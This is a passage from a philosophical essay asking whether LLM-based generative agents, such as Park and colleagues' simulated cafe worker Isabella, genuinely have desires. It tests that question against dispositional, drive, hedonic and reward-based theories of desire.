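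Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also appeal to Jerry Fodor's representational theory, which concerns the agent's internal states. Fodor required states that have a meaning and that cause behaviour, and he required everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires to be largely true of the agent. A sentence about a party has a meaning, and storing it in Isabella's memory helps to cause what she does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have a language of thought, and that it is English. They exaggerate slightly when they write that Isabella met every resident of the town, since Park and colleagues mention only friends and customers, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

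Park and colleagues were more cautious. They compared their characters to animated Disney characters and wrote that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency", though they gave no theory of desire to support this. Mikeda and Goertzel object more specifically that the characters' apparent goals come from the model's inferences about its memories, with no lasting state of need behind them. They want motivation to be part of the machinery that controls an agent, "not only as text the system can generate about itself".

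This objection is right about needs but somewhat unfair about the text. The program feeds the sentence about the party back to the model, which changes what Isabella does, so the sentence does more than describe her. Mikeda and Goertzel also say that their concern is architectural, not metaphysical, so they could accept that Isabella has a desire and deny only that she has a drive.

### Disposition, drive, feeling and reward

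On the dispositional theory, Isabella wants the party without feeling any push towards it. The main reason for doubt is that a model playing a sociable cafe worker might produce much of the same behaviour just by staying in character. We could test this by changing her circumstances. If the owner closed the cafe on the 13th, someone who wanted a party would look for another room and tell the guests. If Isabella kept hanging decorations in the locked cafe, or forgot about the party as soon as it became difficult, we would have much less reason to say she was disposed to bring it about.

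*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) offers a systematic way to make such tests without looking inside the agent. An observer describes each situation in simple terms, records which actions the agent takes in it and what happens next, and then proposes a desire. The method measures how well that desire accounts for the agent's behaviour. If some behaviour still seems purposeless, the observer can propose further desires. This could show whether a desire for a party explains Isabella's behaviour better than a desire to be friendly. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that people who interpret agents informally may deceive themselves by assuming that the agent acts for human reasons. But even an excellent score would support only the dispositional verdict, since Radio Man would get one too.

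Isabella has no bodily drive. She makes breakfast because her plan for the morning includes it. If she skipped meals for a week, the model might infer from her memories that she must be hungry, but this would be an inference about a character who has no body to feed. A drive can also be psychological, so Isabella would have one if the program contained something like Mikeda and Goertzel's need for good relations with others. That need would have to grow while she was alone, and make her more likely to seek company even when her memories and the model's assessment of her options stayed the same.

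On Friedrich's theory, whether Isabella wants the party depends on whether she could feel that it must happen. Sending more invitations wouldn't show that she could. A diary entry saying she couldn't bear to cancel wouldn't show it either, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce what an anxious host would write. We would need independent evidence that such a system has experiences. The hedonic theory has a similar implication, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if it is true and artificial systems can't be conscious, such systems can't have desires.

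Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that desire doesn't require consciousness. If advanced aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. This is a good reason to separate the question of desire from the question of consciousness, but it won't persuade Friedrich. He can reply that we would call the aliens' states desires only because we assumed that creatures who behaved so much like us could feel a need.

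Heathwood's distinction between genuine attraction and a mere disposition to act raises a further difficulty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, and not by rote or through some abnormal process. But Radio Man also reasons towards a goal, and it doesn't attract him. They could answer that his goal came from an abnormal state, whereas Isabella's came from the usual source for an agent of her kind. But that source is a sentence that a researcher typed, and it is hard to see why this would make a party attractive to her.

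Timothy Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, also counts against Isabella, because the language model doesn't change while the simulation runs. If the party goes well, the program can store a sentence recording this, and the model may receive it as input before planning another party. That is more like consulting a diary than like the unconscious process Schroeder has in mind. The theory would no longer count against Isabella if a successful party made her more likely to invite people even after someone had deleted every memory of it. Mikeda and Goertzel's design includes roughly this kind of step: when an action has met the agent's needs, the program strengthens the link between that action and similar situations. On Schroeder's theory, an agent with such a step would have a better claim to want things than Isabella does, especially if its stored goals helped to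 determine what counted as a reward.
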